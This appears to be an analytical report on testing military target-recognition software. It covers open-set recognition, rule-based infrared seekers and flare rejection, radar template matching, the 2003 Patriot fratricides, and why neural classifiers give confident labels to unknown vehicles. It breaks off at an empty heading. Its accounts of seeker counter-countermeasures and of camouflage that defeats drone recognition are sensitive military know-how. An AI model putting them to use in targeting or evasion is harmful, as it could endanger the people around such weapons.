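# Novel inputs and unknown target classes in testing military machine-learning perception

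## Target recognizers and the kinds of novelty they meet

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and identify objects of military interest in sensor data. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, and the early programs did little more than pick out fuzzy bright spots in infrared and radar images. A *recognizer* is the software that assigns a detected object to a target class, such as "T-72 tank". Older weapons had rule-based seekers, for which engineers set the selection rule themselves. Most recognizers are now *learned*, meaning that a training program fits the rule to labelled example images. Schachter (2020) reports in the engineering textbook *Automatic target recognition* that nearly all current systems classify targets with neural networks.

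A military target recognizer will encounter things that were not in its training images, such as a newly introduced enemy vehicle, a familiar truck in new paint, or a forest where nobody collected data. It may then assign a wrong label, with or without a drop in its confidence score. Testers want to know before fielding whether the score will drop. This is hard to determine for a learned recognizer because nobody can read its fitted rule as a list of conditions and look for gaps.

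### From image to declaration

A drone might record an image of a ZIL-131, a six-wheeled army truck of Soviet design, on a road some way behind a front line that farmers, buses and delivery vans also use. The software has to turn the image's many pixels into a short statement. Schachter divides this work into two stages, detection and recognition.

The detector searches the whole image for patches that stand out and passes small cut-outs of them to the next stage, so a vehicle it misses never reaches the classifier. One of the simplest infrared detectors in Schachter's tests takes the average brightness inside a small window and subtracts the average brightness around it. A truck with a hot engine gives a large positive number. A truck that has stood in the cold all night may give a negative number, and the detector then misses it. Ignoring the sign of the difference fixes this, but that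 version scored worse on Schachter's images. Schachter adds that the original would have lost its high rank if more of the vehicles in the test had been colder than the ground. The ranking of detectors therefore depends partly on the mix of test images.

The classifier takes a cut-out and computes a number for each class on its list. Suppose it uses the ten standard classes of MSTAR, a public set of radar images that US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. Shaya (2026) writes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that MSTAR has been the main benchmark for radar recognizers for more than 25 years. Its classes include the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck. For the truck on the road, the output might be 0.91 for "ZIL-131", 0.05 for "BTR-70" (a troop carrier) and close to zero for each of the other eight. The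 largest number usually serves as the *confidence score*, and people often read it as the probability that the answer is right. This is correct only if the recognizer has good *calibration*, which means, for example, that about nine in ten answers with a score near 0.9 are correct.

In the last step, declaration, the system reports a class and a position, reports "unknown", or reports nothing. In most systems a person then reads the report and decides what to do, though the person's share of the work can be small. *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, describes the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against traffic on roads like this one. The operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further steering. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a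 human always authorizes a strike.

### What three sensors show

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so its image of the truck shows outline, colour, paint and markings. A thermal infrared camera records heat, and Schachter describes how a vehicle's engine, exhaust pipe, wheels and driveshaft can look quite different depending on what is running or has run recently. A single truck therefore has many thermal appearances in a day.

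Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from along the flight path into one image. It works at night and through cloud. The truck appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal edges and corners return the pulses strongly, next to a dark shadow that the pulses did not reach. This pattern changes with the *depression angle*, which is how far below horizontal the radar points. Shaya suggests that the shadow's length, the brightest reflecting points and the apparent lean of tall parts towards the radar all change with this angle, but did not test that explanation.

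Because of these differences, an object can be new for one sensor and ordinary for another. White stripes on a truck's sides change a camera image a lot but may barely affect a radar image, while an extra metal plate can do the reverse.

### Closed and open sets

If a milk tanker follows the ZIL-131 down the road, a classifier limited to MSTAR's ten labels has no correct label for it. It will still output one of the ten, most likely the name of a military vehicle.

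*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the standard description of this situation. In *closed-set* recognition, every class that appears in testing was also present in training. In *open-set* recognition, testing may include classes that were absent from training, and the recognizer must classify the known classes correctly and label everything else "unknown" instead of assigning it to the most likely known class. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) distinguishes this from anomaly detection, which flags odd inputs without telling the normal classes apart. A military recognizer has to both flag unfamiliar inputs and tell the known classes apart.

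Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

"Target classes" here means the classes that the recognizer should identify. If training and testing use the same ten classes and the recognizer should identify all ten, openness is 0. If testing covers 40 vehicle types instead, openness rises to about 37%, and with 990 types it rises to about 86%. The formula does not include the number of training images, so adding more images of the same ten vehicles may improve the classifier but does not change openness.

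### Four kinds of novelty

An *unknown class* is a type of object that was not among the labelled classes in training. Examples include the milk tanker, a new enemy vehicle and, if the training data included none, a "technical", which is a commercial pickup with a gun mounted on it. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that nobody would want a recognizer trained on military buses to apply that label to school buses.

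A *new variant* is a version of a known class with different equipment, configuration or damage. MSTAR holds three variants each of the BMP-2 and the T-72, so a tester can train a recognizer on one variant and test it on another. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes these variants as differing slightly in equipment such as side skirts, the plates that cover the upper part of the tracks. Some configuration changes are much larger. Schachter gives the example of the Scud launcher, whose outline changes when the crew raises the missile, which is also when the launcher is most dangerous.

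A vehicle with a *changed appearance* is the same vehicle with the same equipment, but it looks different to the sensor. In June 2026, pictures emerged of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white stripes, which experts thought were meant to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. This was his expectation; RFE/RL had no figures on how the drones performed against striped trucks.

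Finally, the vehicle can be familiar while the scene or viewing geometry is new. Shaya trained a neural network on ATRNet-STAR, a radar set of 40 civilian vehicle models. The network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in fresh images from the two simple scenes in its training data, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. In a separate experiment, Shaya varied the depression angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The exact figures may not carry over to armour because the vehicles were civilian, but the size of the drop is hard to dismiss.

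A recognizer should answer "unknown" when a target belongs to an unknown class, but it should still identify a T-72 without its skirts, in stripes or in an unfamiliar forest. The general machine-learning literature makes nearly the same distinction. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call it *covariate shift* when the distribution of images, P(*x*), changes but the relation between an image *x* and its correct label *y*, P(*y*|*x*), does not. Their example is a dog in a raincoat. They call it *semantic shift* when P(*y*|*x*) changes because new classes have appeared, as when a classifier that can only choose between dogs and cats is shown a fox. They argue that a model needs to handle both, by generalizing to the dog in the raincoat and rejecting the fox.

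These two demands conflict. The striped ZIL-131 and the milk tanker are both *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning they are unlike the training data. A filter that measures only how unusual an image looks would reject both, which is right for the tanker and wrong for the truck. Mahdavi and Carvalho criticize simple rejection thresholds for this reason, because they can reject an image that differs only slightly from the training images. A more tolerant filter would accept the striped truck but would also start to accept tankers.

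Whether a vehicle counts as a variant or a new class depends on the distinctions the user needs as well as on the vehicle itself. Schachter points out that many vehicle types share a chassis and differ only on top, and that no recognizer can tell them apart when only the common part is visible. Several armies build armoured ambulances on the hulls of their troop carriers. Such an ambulance is a variant of the carrier in shape but a protected vehicle under the laws of war, so a recognizer that generalizes from one to the other makes a serious mistake.

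### Two errors and who pays for them

A recognizer can label a non-target vehicle as a target. If a strike follows, it harms the people in and around the vehicle, such as a tanker driver, bus passengers, or sometimes the attacker's own troops. The attacker loses a munition and may later face legal and political consequences. A recognizer can also miss a real target, such as a truck carrying ammunition that will eventually be used against soldiers on the attacker's side.

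Missed targets affect commanders directly, whereas false identifications mostly harm people who had no say in how the system was configured. A strike on a wrongly identified target also can't be reversed, while a missed truck may come past again the next day. Labeling an object "unknown" avoids a false identification but leaves the work of identifying it to an analyst with limited time. If the object is a new enemy vehicle and nobody looks at it, the target is still missed.

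### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

The *detection rate* is the share of real targets that the system declares as targets. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it declares as targets. Testers of complete systems often count false alarms per square kilometre or per hour instead, because an empty landscape has no definite number of non-targets. Both rates depend on a scoring rule. Under one rule that Schachter lists, a detection is correct if the reported point lies within a preset distance of a true target.

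Suppose ten vehicles pass the drone. Five are army trucks of known classes, and the recognizer gives them scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The other five are civilian vehicles of unknown classes, with scores of 0.85, 0.50, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. The system declares a target whenever the score reaches a threshold that the operator can set.

| Threshold | Trucks declared | Detection rate | Civilian vehicles declared | False-alarm rate |
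|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from early radar) plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under that curve, the *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Pairing each truck with each civilian vehicle gives 25 pairs, and the truck scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

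A system with an AUROC of 0.80 can still be wrong in most of its target declarations. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no commander would accept, and doesn't account for how rare targets are. If 1,000 vehicles use the road and only ten are army trucks, then at a threshold of 0.55 the system declares eight of the trucks and 20% of the other 990 vehicles, or 198. About 4% of its 206 declarations are correct.

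### What a requirement cannot list

A tester can check whether a recognizer identifies ten named vehicles at a required rate by collecting images of those ten, but no one can list everything else it might encounter. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper's adaptation of Tolstoy, in which positive examples are all alike, while "each negative example is negative in its own way". According to Schachter, the target list itself often depends on the mission and can change from day to day, and data on some target types are scarce or do not exist. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that training data can have gaps even within the conditions a system is meant for. In their example, a European car's sign reader does not need to read Chinese road signs, but it may also fail on a rare European sign that appeared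 in too few training images. Holland Michel (2021) applies the same reasoning to weapons in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, and expects failures that are certain to occur but impossible to anticipate individually. The openness formula has the same problem, because it requires the number of classes that will appear in use, which nobody knows for a real road in wartime.

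## How rule-based seekers decide, and how their failures were listed

The engineers who built older seekers did not know how many kinds of object their weapons would meet either. But they had written the decision rule themselves, so they could work out from it what would fool the seeker. The set of conditions under which a seeker gives a wrong answer is its *failure envelope*, which is much easier to work out for some rules than for others. An infrared missile may compare two or three measured quantities with fixed limits, while a radar recognizer of the 1990s compared each image with hundreds of stored pictures, or with pictures it calculated as it went along.

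### Telling an aircraft from a flare

A heat-seeking missile steers towards a source of infrared radiation, and an aircraft under attack ejects flares that burn far hotter than its engines. According to *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy textbook, a missile that cannot tell the two apart follows a point between them while they are close together, nearer to the brighter one. As the flare drops away, the point moves with it until the aircraft leaves the seeker's field of view. Most infrared missiles cannot search for a lost target in flight, so the aircraft escapes.

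Missile designers responded with checks on brightness, colour and motion. A flare has to reach high intensity while it is still close to the aircraft, so the brightness in the seeker's view jumps when one ignites. White considers this jump alone too weak a sign to identify a flare, but a missile can use it to switch on other checks.

The colour check works because hotter objects emit a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths. A flare burns at several thousand degrees Celsius, so its ratio of short-wave to long-wave infrared is much higher than an aircraft's. A seeker can measure this ratio with two detectors behind different filters, or with a single detector behind a patterned disc with filters for both bands. *New counter-countermeasure algorithm for two-color infrared seekers* (Oh, Doo and colleagues, 2000) describes a rejection algorithm based on this ratio.

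A seeker can also use motion to tell a flare from an aircraft. A flare has no engine, so it slows sharply in the airstream and falls while the aircraft flies on. The seeker can therefore stop tracking a source that suddenly lags behind the path it had been following.

Each check depends on a physical difference that the other side can try to reduce. White mentions decoys whose spectrum is closer to an aircraft's and decoys that brighten more slowly. White expects every missile to be countered eventually and every countermeasure to be defeated.

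### A failure envelope with two thresholds

A simplified seeker, described here with invented numbers, measures *J*, the factor by which the scene brightens within a tenth of a second, and *C*, the ratio of short-wave to long-wave energy. If *J* is above 2 and *C* is above 1, it rejects the source as a flare. Otherwise it keeps tracking.

| Source | *J* | *C* | Seeker's action | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
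| Aircraft in steady flight | 1.1 | 0.4 | Tracks | Yes |
| Ordinary flare | 8 | 2.5 | Rejects | Yes |
| Aircraft lighting its afterburner | 3 | 0.7 | Tracks | Yes |
| Hot decoy that brightens slowly | 1.5 | 2.5 | Tracks | No |
| Cooler decoy that brightens fast | 5 | 0.7 | Tracks | No |
| Aircraft catching the sun | 4 | 1.6 | Rejects | No |

The two thresholds divide all possible inputs into four regions, and the seeker rejects sources in only one of them. It fails on any decoy in the other three regions and on any aircraft in the rejection region. A tester can identify these kinds of failure before thinking of any examples, then ask what could put an aircraft in the rejection region. Sunlight reflected off the aircraft's skin might, because sunlight is rich in short wavelengths.

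The borders of the regions need more careful testing than the middles. If the seeker's measurement of *C* can be off by 0.2, a suddenly brightening source with a true value anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 may be measured on either side of the border. The air also absorbs some infrared wavelengths more than others, so *C* changes with distance. A tester would want to try each quantity below, at and above its threshold, which makes nine combinations here. A rule with ten quantities needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so even a rule that fits on one page can have an envelope too large to check point by point. Varying the weather would add more combinations.

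Testers cover most of those combinations in simulation. White divides a simulation into models of the scene, the countermeasure and the missile, and some versions put real missile hardware in the loop. Testers can run enough simulations to cover many points along each border, but the accuracy of the results depends on the models. White calls checking them against reality "a difficult, time-consuming, vital, imperfect process".

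Captive-carry tests supply some of that reality by using a real seeker and real flares. An aircraft carries the seeker without launching it, while another aircraft ejects flares in the seeker's view. A van on the ground can carry the seeker instead. Engineers record the seeker's internal signals to learn whether it followed the flare and whether its rejection logic switched on. They need to check the logic because a seeker may ignore a flare only because the flare was too dim. The method's weakness is that the distance to the target hardly changes, whereas a missile in flight closes in within seconds.

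Live firings have no such gap, but they are expensive and therefore rare, and they can mislead too. White recounts a trial from the early 1970s against the Redeye, a shoulder-launched missile. The target drone carried a jammer, a device that sends out pulses of infrared to confuse the seeker. Seventeen missiles missed. The testers turned the jammer off for the eighteenth shot, and it hit. The result did not generalize to later missiles of the same general type, which missed less often and by less. The Redeye's wide misses came from an overload in one stage of the electronics that only it had. It also worked at shorter wavelengths, where a jammer can more easily outshine an aircraft. Engineers could explain the difference because they could follow the signal through the circuit.

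### Matching a radar image to stored templates

A radar image of a vehicle has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and no short list of thresholds separates a tank from a truck. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes how engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory dealt with this. SAIP, short for Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, was a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant to let two image analysts and a supervisor produce a target report in five minutes, a job that had taken seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty.

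The early stages of SAIP used thresholds. On 30 square kilometres of terrain without targets, the detector passed 905 objects that stood out from their surroundings. Checks on properties such as diameter cut these to about 30, and the final stage, a template matcher, left three. About 95% of real targets survived the first stage, 90% the second and 80% the third.

For the template matcher, engineers collected radar images of ten vehicle types from all sides and averaged them into 72 templates per type, one for every 5 degrees of rotation, or 720 in total. The software compares a new object with each template by *mean squared error*. It subtracts the template's brightness from the object's at each pixel, squares the differences and averages them. Suppose an image had only three pixels, with brightnesses 7, 3 and 5. Against a template of 8, 2 and 5, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so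 the error is about 0.7. Against a template of 2, 8 and 5, they are 25, 25 and 0, so the error is about 16.7 and the fit is much worse.

The object may not be centred in its cut-out, so the software also shifts it against each template. The full version tried 625 positions for each of 720 templates, or 450,000 comparisons per object. The software keeps the lowest error for each vehicle type and converts it into a confidence value. If no type matches well enough, it labels the object "unknown". Novak and colleagues do not give the cutoff.

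The test used eight vehicles that had not contributed to the matcher's templates. Six were variants of known types. The other two, a Humvee (a light utility vehicle) and an M35 cargo truck, were confusers, for which the correct answer was "unknown". The M113 in the table, an armoured personnel carrier, is one of the ten known types.

| Radar resolution | Humvee called "unknown" | Humvee called M113 | M35 called "unknown" |
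|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 187 of 244 (77%) | 37 (15%) | 251 of 255 (98%) |
| 0.5 m | 61 of 244 (25%) | 115 (47%) | 242 of 255 (95%) |
| 1.0 m | 22 of 244 (9%) | 145 (59%) | 175 of 255 (69%) |

At the finest resolution, the matcher rejected 88% of all confuser images. At one metre, it labelled nine out of ten Humvee images as targets. The method was the same, but the coarser images had lost the detail that separates a Humvee from an M113. Sharpening the one-metre images with software before matching raised the number of rejected confuser images from 197 to 323 out of 499.

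A matcher that rejects unfamiliar objects can also reject variants of the targets it is meant to find. One T-72 in the test had fuel drums on its rear, which the T-72 used to make the templates did not. At the finest resolution, the matcher called this tank "unknown" in 39 of 255 images (15%) because of the drums, though it never gave it a wrong class. It called a T-72 without side skirts "unknown" in only 4 of 251 images.

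The conditions were also fairly easy, since the same radar imaged all the vehicles at the same site in Alabama in the autumn of 1995. Two confusers are very few, and the result depended on which were chosen. At the finest resolution, the testers would have reported 98% rejection with the M35 alone but 77% with the Humvee alone.

The failure envelope of a template matcher is exactly defined as every image of a non-target that comes within the cutoff of at least one template, plus every image of a target that does not come close enough to the right template. A tester can check any given image against this definition, but can't list all the images that meet it. An image of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500 brightness values, so the envelope is a shape in 2,500 dimensions, whereas the two-threshold seeker had a flat chart with four regions. Someone had to image a Humvee to learn that it resembles an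 M113 at one metre, because nobody could have learned this from the matching rule alone.

The rule did provide an explanation for each answer. SAIP gave analysts the best-matching templates along with the image of the object, so an analyst who doubted an "M113" label could compare them by eye.

SAIP was not purely rule-based either. Its templates came from example images, and one of its earlier filters used weights that a program had calculated from training data. But engineers chose how to compare images with the templates, and anyone can repeat that comparison by hand.

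### Predicting the image from a model

A set of templates has gaps wherever nobody collected images. Verbout, Irving and Hanes reported in The Lincoln Laboratory Journal in 1993 that an earlier template matcher gave "surprisingly poor" results for some target types. The radar's viewing geometry differed between the new image and the best-matching stored one. They improved the matcher by generating reference images from three-dimensional information about the target.

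Collecting more images would not have closed the gaps. A tank's turret turns independently of its hull, so covering both at 5-degree steps would take 72 × 72, or 5,184, templates for one tank at one depression angle. Including a few more depression angles, fuel drums, missing skirts and a hedge that hides the lower half would raise the number of images to hundreds of thousands.

The MSTAR program, best known today for its public radar images, therefore set out to build a recognizer that calculates its references on demand. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, describe the recognizer's core as a cycle of four operations: predict, extract, match and search. Suppose the software starts with the hypothesis that an object is a T-72 facing north-east with its turret forward. It uses a computer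 model of the tank's shape to predict the radar features such a tank would produce, extracts the corresponding features from the real image, and matches the two sets. The search operation then chooses the next hypothesis, perhaps the same tank with its turret turned 30 degrees. It also decides when to stop and report a target type or background clutter.

In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argue that prediction covers far more situations than stored images can, because the software can adjust its prediction to the situation without retraining. They list turned turrets, changed equipment and partly hidden vehicles among the conditions the program had to handle.

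A predicted image is never exactly right, so a mismatch may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or only that the prediction is inaccurate. In *Reasoning support and uncertainty prediction in model-based vision SAR ATR*, Keydel, Williams and colleagues (1999) therefore designed the predictor to account for uncertainty in its predictions. Greater uncertainty makes the system more tolerant of mismatches, including those produced by confusers.

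Flexibility creates a similar problem. The software reports the hypothesis that fits best, and adding hypotheses can only improve the best fit, whether the vehicle is a T-72 or a milk tanker. If the software tries enough turret angles and enough ways a hedge could hide part of the vehicle, some version of some tank may fit the tanker fairly well. The software also has no model of an unknown class, so it can still recognize such a vehicle only by finding that nothing else fits.

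The failure envelope now depends on the matching rule and also on how accurate the shape models and radar calculation are and when the search stops, so no tester could draw it. But each wrong answer comes with a detailed hypothesis, such as a tank facing a certain way with its turret turned left, that a person can check against the image.

Engineers still use parts of this approach. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, has developed a radar identifier that matches templates made entirely from computer models of vehicles. The identifier also maps the matching error in a form people can interpret.

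### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. In 2003 its computer used explicit criteria to sort radar tracks into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so they threaten the Patriot battery. These criteria resemble the flare checks more than the template matcher, so Patriot should be a favourable case for the claim that testers could easily list the failures of rule-based systems.

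In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and had begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how the Patriot system's computer came to classify the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

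The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a radio challenge. The inquiry found these criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. According to the inquiry, the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

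This left IFF as the main safeguard, and it failed on both sides. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know because some power failures produced no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted challenges but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had.

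The crew followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry noted that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It said they had about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, says they had less than ten seconds. A crew with a minute could have watched the track before deciding, but a crew with ten seconds could do little except trust the computer or overrule it.

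The method from the two-threshold example would have led a tester to this case. After reading the criteria, the tester could have asked, without unusual imagination, which friendly aircraft fly like an anti-radiation missile, and then what happens if one of them does not answer the IFF challenge.

The failure was rare, which is partly why it could go unaddressed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units in the campaign. It estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. For illustration, if there were two million independent observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal misclassification, the expected number of such errors would be two, and the chance of at least one would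 be 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles in the same campaign. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor fit for this war.

People had seen both parts of the problem before, so rarity doesn't explain everything. The board wrote that the encrypted IFF mode's poor performance was no surprise after many training exercises. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks, the type of error that killed the Tornado's crew. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, warnings about it did not reach operator training, and the organization still fielded the system. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption.

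Later in the same campaign, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This case challenges the idea of a failure envelope more than the first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that commanders had put launchers on standby after the first accident to allow a second look before firing. The system then produced a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one of them fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

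A tester would not have found this failure by reading the classification criteria, because the criteria may have worked exactly as written on a track that corresponded to no object in the sky. To foresee the accident, the tester would have had to consider together the radar's interference, the firing mode, the meaning of "ready" and the behaviour of a second seeker.

### Readable and learned rules

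The claim that testers could easily list the failures of rule-based systems holds for small rules but weakens quickly as the rules grow. A tester can draw the envelope of a two-threshold seeker in an afternoon, but can only sample that of a template matcher, much as with a learned recognizer. Hawley (2017) called Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. People now often make the same complaint about neural networks.

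With a readable rule, a tester can still start from a wrong answer, work backwards to the measurements that would produce it, and ask what in the world has those measurements. A neural network may contain millions of fitted numbers, none of which has to represent something like descent rate or colour ratio. A tester can use a computer to search quickly for inputs that fool the network, but each one is a single example and may not show much about how far the problem extends.

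The difference is at least as large after an accident. The British inquiry could name the criteria that the Tornado had met, call them too broad and say how to narrow them. If a learned recognizer had made the same mistake, investigators could have replayed the data and confirmed the wrong answer, but they would have had much more trouble saying which property of the track caused it. The usual remedy would be to retrain with more examples. Because retraining can also change the recognizer's answers to other inputs, testers would have to repeat much of their earlier work.

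Many weapons in service still have readable rules. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes that the "vast majority" of AI in weapons systems is rules-based, but gives no figures. This seems to contradict Schachter's statement that nearly all current target recognition systems classify with neural networks. The two may be counting different things, since a weapon can contain a lot of rule-based software and no image recognizer. Cummings also reports significant efforts to bring neural networks, including generative models, into weapons.

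Cummings draws a warning about learned perception from self-driving cars, whose crashes companies must report to the US road-safety regulator. In about half of the crashes in California in 2023, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that was not there. This figure is uncertain, because Cummings infers it from cars that other drivers hit from behind after sudden braking. Another third of the crashes followed unexpected actions by other road users. Developers had anticipated only the two smallest categories, missed obstacles (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). If the categories are roughly right, more than 80% of the crashes were of kinds that nobody had expected before the cars drove on public roads.

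Cummings concludes that governments should build physical test ranges for military AI, because testers who rely on simulation alone may never discover such failures. The Redeye and Patriot trials support this conclusion, but they also show that testers have to interpret the results correctly and somebody has to act on them. By 2017 the Army had changed Patriot's procedures and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

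## Why a trained classifier names an object it has never seen

SAIP's template matcher could label an object "unknown" when no template fitted it well. The usual neural classifier has no such absolute measure of fit, because its last step only compares the known classes' scores with one another.

### From pixels to probabilities

A neural classifier begins with an *encoder*, many layers of arithmetic that turn the pixels into a list of numbers called *features*. A typical feature is large when a particular pattern occurs in the image and near zero otherwise. Real networks have hundreds of features, most without a simple name. The invented network below has only four features and three classes.

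The classifier then multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The sum is the class's raw score, or *logit*. A clear photo of an army truck might give these values:

| Feature | Value in the photo | Weight for "tank" | Weight for "truck" | Weight for "carrier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's cab | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Large wheels | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Turret | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
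| Tracks | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **Logit** | | **0** | **4** | **0.5** |

The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, its probability is

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*)

For "truck" this is 54.6 ÷ (1 + 54.6 + 1.65), or about 0.954. "Tank" gets 0.017 and "carrier" 0.029, and the three add up to one.

Suppose a second image produces logits of −5, −1 and −4.5. The evidence for every class is now far weaker, but "truck" again gets 0.954 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each logit is 5 lower than for the first image, which divides every term in the formula by e⁵, so that factor cancels out.

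Training does not correct this. The standard training objective, *cross-entropy*, assigns each labelled image a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. For the truck photo the penalty is 0.047. Raising the truck logit from 4 to 8 would cut it to 0.0009, so training keeps widening the gap between the correct class and the others. Every training image carries a label from the list, so the network is never rewarded for scoring all classes low. The formula that converts logits to probabilities also cannot express "none of these", since its least certain output is one third for each class. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a paper co-written with the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the same reason for target recognizers' confident errors on unknown vehicles.

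Adding a class called "other" to the classifier works as a remedy only when the training examples for that class resemble the unknown objects that turn up later. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

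### High confidence far from the training data

Logits can also grow without better evidence. Doubling every feature value in the truck photo doubles the logits to 0, 8 and 1, and "truck" rises to 0.999. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks behaves this way when the input itself moves far enough from the training data.

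A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, each logit is a straight-line function of the input. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing number, the set of active ReLUs eventually stops changing, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. For almost any image, one logit has the highest rate and pulls away from the rest, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1 as the multiplier grows.

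The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rates of change in the same region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs without an upper limit, which is a much more serious restriction because pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. The proof does not cover networks with other kinds of components, such as the attention layers in vision transformers.

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Networks trained on four standard image sets still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. No rejection threshold on the softmax probability would catch these images without also rejecting most known objects.

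Real objects on a road don't look like noise, so the results for ordinary pictures of other things are more useful. The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The last column is for a network that Hein and colleagues also trained to give low confidence on noise.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
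|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (known classes) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Objects from 100 other classes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Confidence falls only slightly on unfamiliar images. The special training fixed the problem for noise and mostly for house numbers, but did nothing for photos of other objects. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents extreme confidence on inputs far from the training data. That guarantee is of limited use for a milk tanker, because a photo of one taken by the same camera on the same road isn't far from that data.

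### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar vehicle

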